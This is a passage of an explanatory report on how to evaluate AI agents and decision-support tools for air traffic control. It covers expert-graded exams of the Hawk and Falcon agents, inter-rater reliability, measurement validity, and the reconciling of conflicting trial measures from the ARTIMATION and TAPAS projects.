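| Do explanations help controllers act sooner? | Time from six minutes before the closest point to the instruction that resolves the conflict | Controller's account of what they were waiting for |
| Can controllers tell good advice from bad? | Acceptance of correct and of wrong advisories in the runs with planned errors | Confidence in each decision, from 1 to 5 |
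| Does the AI add to workload? | Time taken to accept aircraft from the neighbouring sector | Raw NASA-TLX after each run, with the six ratings shown separately |
| Do controllers keep the full picture? | SAGAT answers at each level, in separate runs | SASHA_Q after those runs |
| Does trust match the AI's ability? | Acceptance rate for each type of conflict, compared with the AI's accuracy for that type | TiA questionnaire, and a trust rating for each type of conflict |
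| Do controllers understand the AI? | Correct predictions of which aircraft it will turn | Coded comments from the replay |

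## Using expert assessors to judge the AI

The invented trial takes a day of each controller's time. Much of that time would be wasted if the AI regularly proposed turns that any instructor would call poor, so a quicker test can come first. Experts watch the AI do the whole task alone in the simulator and grade its work as they would a trainee's. Their grades can show whether the advice is good enough to give to operators, though not how operators will respond to it.

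Automatic measures can't fully replace the experts. Suppose an AI climbs one aircraft through another's altitude because it predicts that they will pass 6 miles apart. If the prediction holds, the log will contain no loss of separation. An instructor would still mark the climb as unsafe, because an unexpected wind could shrink the gap below 5 miles. The simulator in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* computes losses of separation, fuel use and the number of instructions. Its developers added expert assessment because these measures leave out much of what makes a decision appropriate.

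In the invented trial, the experts' notes on the mistakes the AI made while controlling alone would later be a good source of realistic wrong advisories.

Expert review can be informal. In an early Project Bluebird test described by Karp and Iannotta, an AI controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers worked the sector above. The controllers then commented on the AI's performance. Controllers' comments also exposed faults in the simulator, such as a sector with the wrong shape.

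### An exam for software agents

Machine Basic Training, which Carvell and colleagues published in January 2026, turns this kind of review into an exam. It adapts the NATS basic course for software agents, which are programs that control traffic by themselves. The course follows British regulations, and trainees demonstrate 39 of its objectives in practical exercises. Written and oral exams cover subjects such as aviation law. Over a year, the team held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which parts of the course should apply to a machine.

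The team left out two of the six competencies graded on the course. It left out communication because the agents send instructions through software instead of speaking on the radio, and human factors because it has not yet worked out what the machine equivalent of a trainee's attitude or resilience after a mistake would be. The team also broke the competencies down into 64 finer criteria, of which it excluded 22 and included three only partly. One excluded criterion is the use of correct altitudes for eastbound and westbound flights, so an agent could pass and still make the kind of mistake that a controller had to work around in Hah and colleagues' trial.

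Agents can practise on about 30 exercises but, like trainees, don't see the exam exercises in advance. Each agent controls three 30-minute exam runs while an instructor watches. For each competency, the instructor chooses one of four grades (fully, mostly, partly or not achieved) and writes down the evidence. A certified assessor then reads the three reports together and rates each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. A small isolated error will probably not fail a candidate, but a repeated one may. A candidate must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass.

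The exam also depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces flight paths. Training specialists built each conflict by hand, and an aircraft that climbs slightly faster than intended could remove the conflict. The team replayed trainees' logged instructions in the new simulator and compared the flight paths with those from the college. In the three exam exercises, the average errors were below 0.3 miles horizontally and 40 feet vertically. In the worst exercise, 8 per cent of aircraft strayed more than 2.5 miles or 500 feet from the college's flight paths, and the team checked these aircraft by hand for conflicts that had appeared or disappeared.

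### Hawk and Falcon

Two agents, Hawk and Falcon, took the exam. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules drawn from training material and interviews with experts. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another shortens their routes. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and altitudes, which an evolutionary algorithm adjusts to find safe and efficient plans.

| Competency | What instructors look for | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
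| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Separation that holds even without further instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Accurate turns, timely climbs and descents | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Plans that allow for future traffic | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination | Aircraft leave the sector as agreed with its neighbours | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
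| Communication | Correct and clear radio calls | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Human factors | Attitude to training, resilience after mistakes | Not assessed | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Safety was the main weakness, although neither agent had a loss of separation. According to the assessor's comments, Falcon in several situations did not ensure that the aircraft would stay apart, and Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed to ensure separation six times. A count of losses alone would have missed these problems.

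Developers can build part of this standard into software. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer agent, Mallard, designed to simulate each plan before acting on it. The simulations include changes in wind, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact. So far, Mallard has had only walkthroughs with controllers and tests in simplified scenarios.

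The written reports helped Hawk's developers. In January, the assessor noted three cases of aircraft missing their agreed exit altitude, one of which involved two other sectors. The developers changed Hawk to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft left at the right altitude. But Carvell and colleagues mention only three exam exercises, so Hawk was probably tested on the same ones both times, and its developers had read detailed criticism of its work on them before the second test. The reported changes are general, but some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

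Falcon's low grade for controlling is harder to interpret. Kent and colleagues point out that optimisers often find routes that meet every mathematical constraint but look erratic to controllers and are awkward to put into standard radio phrases. An odd but safe route might be acceptable from an agent working alone, but in decision support a controller has to check the route and read it out to the pilot. However, the instructors grade against the technique they teach, so they would probably also mark down an agent that had found a better technique.

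Computing power also affected the results. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by the air traffic industry's trade body, CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS explains that the developers had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam. He blames the agent's failure on processing power and considers the method sound. He may be right, but a controller at work would get advice from the version that can run in real time, so that is the version to examine.

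### Agreement between instructors

A grade is of little use if another instructor would have given a very different one. To check how well instructors agreed, Carvell and colleagues had at least seven of them independently score each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The researchers report two measures of inter-rater reliability (how consistently different people score the same work). In an invented example that illustrates both measures, three instructors rank four runs from best (1) to worst (4).

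| Run | Instructor 1 | Instructor 2 | Instructor 3 | Sum of ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Spearman's rho compares two instructors at a time. For n runs without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n³ − n)

Instructors 1 and 2 differ by one place on each of runs B and C, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The other two pairs of instructors give 0.6 and 0, so the mean is 0.47.

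Kendall's W compares all the instructors at once. If they agree, the sums of ranks spread widely around their average, here 7.5. If they disagree, the sums bunch together. For m instructors,

W = 12 × (sum of squared deviations from the average) / (m² × (n³ − n))

The squared deviations add up to 29, so W is 348/540 = 0.64.

Carvell and colleagues also found a W of 0.64, but with a mean rho of 0.59. The same W reflects better agreement in their test because W tends to be higher with fewer instructors. If instructors ranked runs at random, W would average 0.33 with three of them and 0.14 with seven. Without ties, the two measures follow from each other:

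W = (1 + (m − 1) × mean rho) / m

The second figure therefore adds almost nothing to the first. The researchers also shuffled the scores many times to see how much agreement would occur by chance, and the actual agreement was far higher. The instructors scored agents about as consistently as they scored trainees.

Beating chance is a low bar, and 0.59 is only moderate agreement between two instructors. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the benefit of extra raters, gives a rough idea of how much averaging would help:

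reliability with k instructors = 0.59k / (1 + 0.59(k − 1))

It gives 0.81 for three instructors and 0.91 for seven. A provider whose decision depends on the grades should have about three instructors score each run.

Rank measures also ignore how strictly each instructor grades. If one instructor graded every run one step lower than another, rho would still be 1, although the stricter one might fail a candidate whom the other passed. Carvell and colleagues report similar results from intraclass correlation, which can account for such differences, but they give no figures. They also compared individual scores with the most common score for each run and found strong agreement.

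### Letting controllers see what the agent considers relevant

An instructor's report can identify a poor decision without explaining why the software made it. In the November 2026 think-aloud study described earlier, Procter and colleagues gave controllers more information by marking relevant aircraft. For Hawk, the display marked aircraft at risk of losing separation with the selected one. Falcon plans for interacting aircraft together, so the display also marked aircraft relevant to those aircraft, and so on. A scrolling list showed each agent's recent instructions.

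The markers let controllers trace Hawk's excess caution to its handling of slow catch-ups. Without the markers, they might have seen only a needless instruction and had to guess the reason for it. The fault can be fixed by changing how Hawk assesses such catch-ups. Making Hawk less cautious in general would be a mistake, because in its exams it often took too little care to ensure separation.

Even with the markers, controllers could not work out why Hawk kept one aircraft on an assigned heading when the aircraft could have returned to its own route. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so it had no further plan to show them. Controllers saw a benefit in Falcon's complete plans, but one comment was "it is a lot to interpret".

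Seeing an agent's reasoning also didn't guarantee that controllers would trust it. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust an agent that is both transparent and safe if its work falls short of their professional standards. The findings are preliminary, and the researchers don't say how many controllers took part. Because the controllers were only watching, it's unclear whether the markers would help a busy controller reject a bad advisory.

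### Does a pass mean the same for a machine?

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes the reliability of scoring from construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to. Seven instructors could agree perfectly about an agent's work in the exam and still be wrong about what it would do elsewhere.

Even for a human, passing the basic course only gives access to advanced training. The exam is also only part of the evidence about a person, since credentialing (checking that someone may practise a profession) covers education and training too, according to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 18* (2026). Some of what a qualification implies is never tested. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that a commanding officer who qualifies a military pilot is trusting that pilot's judgement in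 abnormal conditions, whereas the aircraft's safety clearance assumes that a qualified pilot will fly it.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that a test designed for people may measure something different in a machine. To compare scores across groups, researchers first need to establish measurement invariance:

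F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the test score, ξ is the underlying ability, g is the group and F is the distribution of scores. The equation means that people and machines with the same ability should have the same chance of each score.

The same coordination grade can mean different things for a trainee and for Falcon. A trainee who gets every aircraft to its agreed exit altitude has probably kept track of the agreements and noticed early when one was at risk. Falcon's developers built the exit conditions into its optimisation as a constraint, so its grade is good evidence that aircraft will leave correctly in similar traffic, but weak evidence of any wider skill at coordination. The usual statistical check for whether a grade measures the same skill in both groups (measurement invariance) needs a large sample, and Project Bluebird has only five mature agents.

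Sühr and colleagues focus mainly on language models that take tests of intelligence or personality. Their objection applies less to Machine Basic Training, because keeping simulated aircraft apart is part of the job itself rather than a sign of a hidden trait. The grades are sound evidence of how the agent handles traffic like that in the exam, but they are weak grounds for assuming that it has the other abilities that humans who pass usually have.

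In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) view human exams more favourably, suggesting that familiar licensing routines may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists. That is plausible, and a familiar standard also helps instructors give useful criticism. But a controller who hears that an AI has passed the basic course may wrongly trust it to notice when a pilot reads back the wrong altitude, which is another of the 22 excluded criteria.

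A safer approach is to list what an examiner would expect of a trainee who has passed, and to test the agent on each point separately.

| Expected of a trainee who passes | Why it remains open for an agent | Separate test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent work in new traffic | Three clean runs are compatible with failure in up to 63 per cent of runs | Thousands of fast simulated runs, with instructors reviewing the suspicious ones |
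| Noticing misunderstandings with pilots | Instructions go through software | Runs in which pilots mishear instructions |
| Coping with missing or late radar data | The exam does not test for it | Runs with gaps and delays in the data |
| Adapting when a colleague changes the plan | The agent controls the traffic alone | A trial with controllers |

The last row matters most for decision support. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* presents a near-future case study in which an agent that has passed Machine Basic Training advises a controller in a live London sector. The controller can change or reject every recommendation, and a safety officer watches the trial. Requiring the agent to pass first is reasonable, but in the exam it only dealt with traffic it had arranged itself. If a controller changes its 15-degree turn to 20 degrees, the agent's next advisory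 has to fit the controller's plan. A simulator trial with controllers should therefore come between the exam and the live sector.

IDA, an American defence research institute, proposes evidence-based licensure. An authority would license a system only for the conditions identified in testing, while evidence of its dependability accumulates during development and use. In some cases the licence would cover only particular combinations of people and system. For the invented AI, a first licence might let it advise on crossing conflicts in light traffic, and only with controllers who have trained with it.

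## Combining the measures when they disagree

The invented trial has eight questions and at least two measures for each, so some results will conflict. Controllers might say that the explanations helped them act sooner, while the log shows no difference in response time. The provider will learn more by finding out why the two results differ than by reporting whichever it prefers or averaging them into a score with no clear meaning.

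### Setting the results side by side

Health researchers often have to reconcile questionnaires with interviews, and some of them use a method called a triangulation protocol. *Electronic screen technology use and connection to nature in Canadian adolescents* lists its six steps, which run from picking out the key findings of each source to reviewing the combined results with the people concerned. Adapted to a simulator trial, the procedure could look like this:

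1. Different people analyse the log, the questionnaires and the interviews without seeing each other's results. An analyst who knows that response times did not improve may hear more doubt in the interviews than is there.
2. For each question, they write down what each source found in one line, with the size of the effect, its uncertainty, and the people and runs it covers.
3. They put these lines in a table with one row per question.
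4. Two people independently label each row as agreement, partial agreement, disagreement or silence, then discuss the rows they labelled differently.
5. For each disagreement, the team goes back to the replays and interviews of particular controllers to look for the cause.
6. The team shows the result to some of the controllers, who can point out misreadings.

"Silence" means that one source has a finding and another has nothing on the subject. *Implementation and acceptability of high efficiency particulate air filters*, a study of care homes, uses the label this way. Silence is easy to mistake for approval. If no controller mentions workload in the interviews, workload may have been fine, or the interviewer may not have asked.

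None of the four labels fits an imprecise result, so it helps to add a fifth, "inconclusive". Suppose explanations save 1 second on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 seconds slower to 6 seconds faster. This result doesn't contradict the controllers who say they acted sooner, because a saving of 5 seconds is still plausible.

Agreement between two measures is also stronger evidence when they could easily have differed. A questionnaire and a debriefing both record the same person's opinion on the same afternoon, so they will often match even if that opinion is mistaken. A match between the log and the debriefing is stronger evidence because the log doesn't depend on the person's opinion.

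To look for a cause, the team can take a theme from one source and trace it through the others, which *Methodologic and Data-Analysis Triangulation in Case Studies* calls "following a thread". Suppose four controllers rate the explanations as clear but respond more slowly with them. The team uses the log to find the conflicts these controllers took longest to respond to, then watches the replays. In most of the replays, the controller reads the explanation and then measures the distance between the aircraft by hand. In the debriefing, two of the four say they wanted to check the figure. The explanations were clear but left out something the controllers needed before they would act.

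Some disagreements will remain unexplained, and the provider should publish them as they are. *Discrepancies between qualitative and quantitative evaluation of randomised controlled trial results* points out that a disagreement is not a failure of the study and can lead to new findings. But the pass criteria stay the same, so a result in which aircraft lose separation cannot pass because the ratings were good.

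### Common causes of disagreement

When two measures disagree, both results are often correct because they measure different things. In the invented trial, response time covers the few minutes around each conflict, whereas NASA-TLX covers the whole 25-minute run. An AI could help controllers resolve conflicts sooner and still raise their workload, because they have to monitor it between conflicts. The team can check this by comparing how quickly controllers accept new aircraft during conflicts and between them.

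Skilled operators also maintain their performance by working harder. Suppose controllers resolve conflicts equally soon with and without explanations on the AI display, but with explanations they take 12 seconds instead of 8 to accept an aircraft from the neighbouring sector, and rate their effort 15 points higher. The explanations are taking up attention, and the controllers are compensating with extra effort. On a busier day they may have no effort to spare, and conflicts would then take longer to resolve. It is at least as worrying if effort falls, speed stays the same and controllers accept more wrong advisories, because they have probably stopped checking them.

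Ratings reflect what people like as well as what helps them. Controllers may favour a display because it resembles the one they use at work, or because it is colourful and new. Someone who likes a display will tend to rate it highly on everything, including speed. Researchers can separate liking from usefulness more easily if they ask for a particular occasion when the display helped and then watch that moment in the replay.

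With a small sample, measures can also disagree by chance. If two independent measures each have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, exactly one of them will detect it half the time. A significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on another is therefore weak evidence of a real conflict, so the team should compare the effect sizes and their confidence intervals.

Before considering any of these causes, the team should check that the figures come from the same people and the same runs. Readers can easily get this wrong with ARTIMATION, the project that recorded controllers' brain activity.

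### ARTIMATION's three displays

ARTIMATION tested whether explanations help controllers understand and accept an algorithm's solutions to conflicts. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (2024), describe a test with 21 participants at ENAC in Toulouse. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidate solutions, looked for turns that would resolve each conflict with short routes and few instructions. Participants saw the result in three forms:

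- The solution-only display, which the researchers call the "black box", showed the new flight paths, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- The heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would cause a conflict, based on all the paths the algorithm had tried.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step in a series of pictures. It could also include a less efficient alternative and the solution that would still work if the controller delayed.

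For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic and then studied one of the displays for up to a minute, with the option to move on after 30 seconds. Next they drew the solution they would give and answered questions about the AI's proposal. The hard conflicts involved more aircraft or more difficult surrounding traffic than the easy ones. A Latin square varied the order of the displays.

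The aircraft did not respond to the participants' drawings, and participants had no pilots to talk to and no other conflicts to watch for. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) calls the test a low-fidelity human-in-the-loop simulation, but it is not a trial under the definition used here because the participants' actions did not affect the traffic.

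The team could still have taken some objective measures of performance, such as how long participants stayed on each display after the first 30 seconds, or how far apart each drawn solution would have kept the aircraft. Neither result appears in the project's main papers, and Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors.

#### Whom the ratings cover

The 2024 paper has a table of average ratings for a set of statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Two of the statements are about understanding.

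| Statement | Conflicts | Solution only | Heat map | Storyboard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The averages in the table cover only nine experts and no students, though a reader would naturally assume they cover all 21 participants. The same figures had already appeared in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2022), which presents them as preliminary results from nine experts with more than ten years' experience. One average is 4.56, which is possible with nine whole-number ratings (41 divided by 9) but not with 21, where the nearest possible averages are 4.52 and 4.57. The 2022 paper's method section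 describes 16 people aged 21 to 29, but this description seems to be left over from another study.

The sources also differ on the makeup of the full group. The abstract of the 2024 paper lists 10 experts and 11 students, while its main text lists 11 experts and 10 students. Cocchioni and colleagues and Cartocci and colleagues also give 11 and 10, so the numbers in the abstract are probably swapped. Seven of the 11 experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers working in research or training.

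The nine experts' ratings of the two statements followed different patterns because the statements cover different things. Adding an explanation made the solution harder to take in, by nearly a full point on easy conflicts. It did not improve the experts' sense of why the algorithm had chosen that solution, which was the purpose of the explanations. That rating had little room to improve on easy conflicts, where it was already 4.33 without an explanation, but it had plenty of room on hard conflicts, where all three displays scored 3.44. Perhaps experienced controllers can work out the reason from the flight paths alone. They may also have overestimated their understanding, which nobody tested.

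The 2022 paper nevertheless concludes that more explanation increases situation awareness and trust. The experts' average agreement that the tool improved their situation awareness was 3.00 with the solution only, 3.11 with the heat map and 3.22 with the storyboard. With nine experts, one person choosing the next number up raises the average by 0.11. The confidence ratings, in the same order, were 2.89, 3.22 and 3.11, and these differences are also too small to support a conclusion.

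#### Students and experts

The 2024 paper, which analyses all 21 participants, reports that they understood the solution-only display significantly better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either alternative. This preference came mainly from the experts. Students rated all three displays as more acceptable than the experts did, with no significant difference between the displays. Students also reported more trust in the advice and agreed with it more often. Across all participants, trust did not differ significantly between displays.

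The paper also gives average ratings for understanding how the algorithm reached its solution. Experts averaged 4.0 with the solution only, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard, and students averaged 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. These averages probably combine both statements, in which case the lower scores reflect the difficulty of reading the displays, not that explanations made the reasons less clear. The expert averages cannot come from the "I understand why" statement alone, because the first nine experts gave the storyboard an average of 3.83 on that statement. The other two would have needed ratings below 1, the bottom of the scale, to bring the average down to 3.2.

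In the debriefings, eight of the first nine experts preferred the solution-only display, and the 2024 paper reports the same preference for all 11, one of whom also liked the idea of the heat map. They said the solution-only display was quicker to read and closer to the tools they knew. One said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool". They complained that the heat map covered other information on the radar screen and used red, which normally signals a need for immediate action.

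Students were more divided. The 2024 paper says that they generally favoured the heat map, but when asked about future use, six of the ten chose the solution only, three the heat map and one the storyboard. They may have found the heat map the most attractive display but preferred to work with the solution only. They praised the heat map's colours and the freedom to find their own route, but noted that it took longer to read in complex conflicts.

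The 2024 paper also reports a strong correlation between acceptance and "human performance", meaning participants' own ratings of things like usability, trust and improvement at work. The correlation therefore shows that people who liked the displays also thought the displays helped them, but not that they controlled traffic better.

#### Brain and skin signals

The EEG "acceptance" index, which compares activity on the two sides of the forehead, differed from the questionnaire results. Experts scored highest with the storyboard, which none of them preferred in the debriefings, and students scored highest with the heat map. The researchers suggest that the index captures an instinctive reaction, while the questionnaires reflect both longer thought about practical use and the experts' familiarity with plain displays.

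That is possible, but none of the differences was significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.1. Chance is a simpler explanation, and several members of the team had already studied how small samples affect such measures. In *The Sample Size Matters*, Vozzi, Ronca and colleagues (2021) recorded 36 people watching television adverts, then recalculated three physiological indices, including this one, for hundreds of smaller groups drawn from the same people. For a general index of frontal brain activity, 5 per cent of the groups of 20 and 24 per cent of the groups of 16 gave results that no longer correlated significantly with those of the full sample. Shorter adverts required more people. ARTIMATION had 10 or 11 people in each group, and they looked at each display for a minute at most.

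Participants also wore sensors that recorded skin conductance, a common indicator of stress. The 2024 paper lists stress among the things the team wanted to assess but gives no result for it.

#### The 2026 analysis of the heat map

Cartocci and colleagues (2026, *Brain Informatics*) compared the solution-only display with the heat map and left out the storyboard. The EEG workload index was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034), and the effect was similar in experts and students. Participants' ratings of how the displays affected their work did not differ.

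The fall in workload is ARTIMATION's strongest evidence in favour of explanations, but it is fragile. The standardised difference, calculated from the published test statistic, is about 0.5. With 21 people, a difference below about 0.46 would not have been significant, so the true effect is probably smaller than the observed one. The display accounted for only 1.6 per cent of the total variation in the workload index, and most of the variation came from differences between people.

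It is also unclear whether the lower workload was beneficial. The heat map may have spared participants the effort of imagining which other turns would work, or they may have found it confusing and put less thought into it. Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could reduce errors and speed up decisions, but the experiment lacked the performance data needed to tell these possibilities apart.

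The two papers contradict each other on whether people wanted to use the heat map. Both used the same combined rating of wanting to use the tool and liking its interface. The 2024 paper reports that the solution-only display scored significantly higher than the heat map (p = 0.033), while the 2026 paper reports the reverse (p = 0.048).

The 2026 claim that the heat map scored higher overall is hard to reconcile with the other data. The first nine experts averaged 3.5 for the solution-only display and about 2.5 for the heat map. For the heat map to score higher overall, the remaining participants, nearly all of them students, would have had to favour it strongly. That should have produced a clear difference between students and experts in how they responded to the heat map, but Cartocci and colleagues found no significant difference. Their statistical test shows that the two displays scored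 differently but not which one scored higher, so the paper most likely reports the direction the wrong way round. The team has deposited its data in a public archive, so another researcher could check which display scored higher.

### The ARTIMATION results side by side

The table applies the procedure to these results. Where the ratings come only from the first nine experts, it says so.

| Question | Ratings | Brain and skin signals | Debriefings | Label |
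| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which display is easiest to take in? | Solution only, by 0.8 to 1.0 points (nine experts) | No direct measure | Experts found the solution only quickest to read | Agreement, with signals silent |
| Do explanations show why the AI chose a solution? | No difference (nine experts) | No direct measure | Participants thought the more visual displays brought out the reasons better, and saw a use for them in training | Disagreement |
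| Does the heat map reduce mental effort? | No difference in rated effect on work (all 21) | Lower EEG workload than with the solution only (all 21) | Most controllers expected that checking explained advice would add work | Disagreement |
| Which display do experts want? | Solution only | Highest index with the storyboard, not significant | Solution only, all 11 | Agreement, with signals inconclusive |
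| Which display do students want? | No significant difference | Highest index with the heat map, not significant | Six for the solution only, three for the heat map, one for the storyboard | Inconclusive |
| Do explanations raise trust? | No significant difference (all 21) | No direct measure | Trust has to come from training and briefing | Partial agreement |
| Do explanations affect stress? | Not asked | Skin conductance recorded, no result reported | No clear finding | Silence |
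| Do explanations make control faster or safer? | Opinions only | No direct measure | Opinions only | Silence on actual performance |

The table gives good support for the conclusion that experienced controllers with a minute or less to study a single conflict find the plain solution easier to read and prefer it. The ratings and debriefings agree on this, and the experts gave specific reasons that designers can act on, such as the hidden aircraft information and the use of red. But both reflect the opinions of the same few people, who had years of practice with plain displays and very little with the others. Their preference might weaken after a few weeks with a less cluttered heat map.

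The ratings and debriefings may disagree about reasons because the ratings asked about a particular solution the expert had just seen, while the debriefings also covered what trainees might learn from the displays. An explanation could add nothing for an expert who already understands the conflict but still help a student who doesn't. The project has separate student averages for understanding, but they probably combine both statements, so they cannot settle this.

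Replays would normally help to find a cause, but there are none for mental effort because the participants weren't controlling live traffic. The EEG recorded how hard people worked while they looked at a picture with nothing else to do. The controllers in the debriefings were thinking of a busy sector, where working on one conflict takes time away from all the others. Both findings could be right, because a display can make one problem easier to think about and still hold the controller's attention for too long.

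CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* summarizes the project's results as demonstrating "operational feasibility and partial trust". "Partial trust" fairly describes confidence ratings close to the middle of the scale, but this test could not establish operational feasibility, since the last row of the table contains only opinions.

A follow-up in which the aircraft respond could fill that row and resolve the disagreement about effort. Controllers would handle a full sector with the solution only and with the heat map, while the team recorded EEG and how long controllers took to give the first instruction and to accept new aircraft. If the EEG index fell with the heat map and controllers also accepted new aircraft sooner, the heat map would be saving them effort. If the index fell but new aircraft waited longer, the heat map would be drawing attention away from the rest of the sector,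 as the experts feared.

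## Turning trial findings into transparency requirements

A programmer who learns that experienced controllers found a heat map cluttered still does not know what to change. Somebody has to turn the finding into a transparency requirement, a checkable statement of what the system must show, to whom and when. One example is "When the AI proposes a turn, the controller's radar screen shows the predicted distance between the two aircraft." A tester can check this in a minute, but establishing whether a trial justified the requirement takes longer.

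The European project TAPAS, which the Spanish research centre CRIDA coordinated from 2020 to 2022, aimed to produce transparency requirements. The team drafted them with operational experts, built two AI tools, had operators use the tools in a simulator, and then revised the requirements.

### Dividing the work before designing the display

The team first divided the tasks between human and machine at each of the three automation levels, because this division determines what the operator has to know. Level 1 is current practice. At level 2, the operator must accept or refuse a proposal, and so needs to see its consequences beforehand. At level 3, the operator only monitors, and needs to see what the AI has just done and whether it is still working properly.

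According to CORDIS, the project's first draft of the transparency requirements was due in month 6, a description of the first tool in month 11, and both the preliminary trial results and a first draft of the final principles in month 14. Valle and colleagues report that operational experts helped define the requirements for the tools and refined them in several workshops.

One tool was for flow managers, who plan traffic the day before the flights, and the other was for executive controllers, who have minutes to decide. A requirement that holds for both is more likely to hold elsewhere. But the tools also differed in their AI, their displays and the kind of information they gave, so time pressure may not explain a difference between the two trials' results.

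### A flow-management tool with an imitator

The flow-management tool removes hotspots by delaying flights on the ground or capping their altitude. *Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the software, which treats each of the roughly 7,000 flights in a day as a separate decision-maker. Every ten simulated minutes, a flight can add between 0 and 10 minutes to its own ground delay, up to a set maximum. A neural network called a deep Q-network estimates how well each of these eleven options would turn out in the long run. It learned to do so by reinforcement learning, trying out delays in simulation and receiving rewards or penalties for the results.

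The reason for a delay can be hard to find because the flights affect one another. A flight that was not in any hotspot at the start may still have to wait because delays to other flights have created a new hotspot on its route.

Nobody can read such reasons from a neural network, so the team trained decision trees to imitate the network. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests, such as whether demand in a sector exceeds a certain number, and the path through those tests can serve as an explanation. A flow manager could pick a flight and see what favoured its delay and what would have favoured a different delay.

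Such an explanation describes the tree rather than the network it imitates, so its value depends on how closely the tree matches the network. Trees trained on single days of traffic agreed with the network in 90 to 98 per cent of cases. At the lower figure, one explanation in ten would lead to a delay the network did not choose. Even when the two agree, the tree may have reached the same result for different reasons. The longest path in each tree was also too long for almost anyone to check while working. It had between 24 and 28 steps after training on one day of traffic, and between 31 and 35 after training on four days.

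### Three days of flow management

In June 2021, operational staff of ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic provider, tried the tool for three days at CRIDA in Madrid. They worked with traffic from busy days in the summer of 2019, using a EUROCONTROL platform that simulates the European network. One screen showed the kind of demand charts flow managers normally use, and a second showed the AI's solutions and explanations. The team observed the operators as they worked, debriefed them, and gave them questionnaires on situation awareness, automation and workload.

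The published accounts differ on some details. Valle and colleagues write that the first day was for training, whereas Kravaris and colleagues report that the operators had two days to get to know the tools. The operators completed eight exercises across the three levels, an average of fewer than three per level. Valle and colleagues write that the trial's traffic was in neither the training data nor the test data, but Kravaris and colleagues mention a separate evaluation of the AI in the scenarios chosen for the trial. If the trial's traffic did overlap with either dataset, this would matter little for comments on the display, but it would make the AI's solutions look better than they would be on a new day's traffic.

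At level 1, the operators handled small overloads efficiently but found it very hard to solve everything by hand, even for the Madrid area alone. In their normal work, EUROCONTROL's CASA program (Computer Assisted Slot Allocation) calculates the delays once they have decided to restrict traffic in a sector. The trial had no CASA, so the operators worked out delays manually, and comparing level 1 with the higher levels overstates the AI's benefit.

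At level 2, the operators solved more complex hotspots with the AI's proposals. They could test a proposal in a what-if display and then publish all or part of it, but publishing only part did not always work because the delays depended on one another. Valle and colleagues describe the choice as all or nothing. At level 3, the AI handled low and medium overloads well but imposed very long delays for heavy or prolonged ones. Flow managers would normally also use other measures for such overloads, such as changing how the airspace is divided into sectors.

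The operators nevertheless considered level 3 feasible and did not want many explanations from it. They pointed out that they already trust CASA, although they cannot see how it calculates. CASA is a weak precedent for the TAPAS network, which follows no rule that anyone could state in a sentence. CASA assigns delays on a first-come, first-served basis, a rule that people can know without seeing the calculation, and the operators have long experience of its results.

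### A conflict tool with facts and a ranking

For the conflict tool, the team chose a different kind of transparency. *Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI that receives flight positions and plans every 30 seconds from SACTA, the platform Spanish controllers use. When it predicts a conflict, it can propose a climb or descent of one level, a turn of 10 or 20 degrees, a speed change of 7 knots, or a direct route to one of the next four waypoints. For turns and speed changes, it also chooses a duration of 30 seconds to three minutes.

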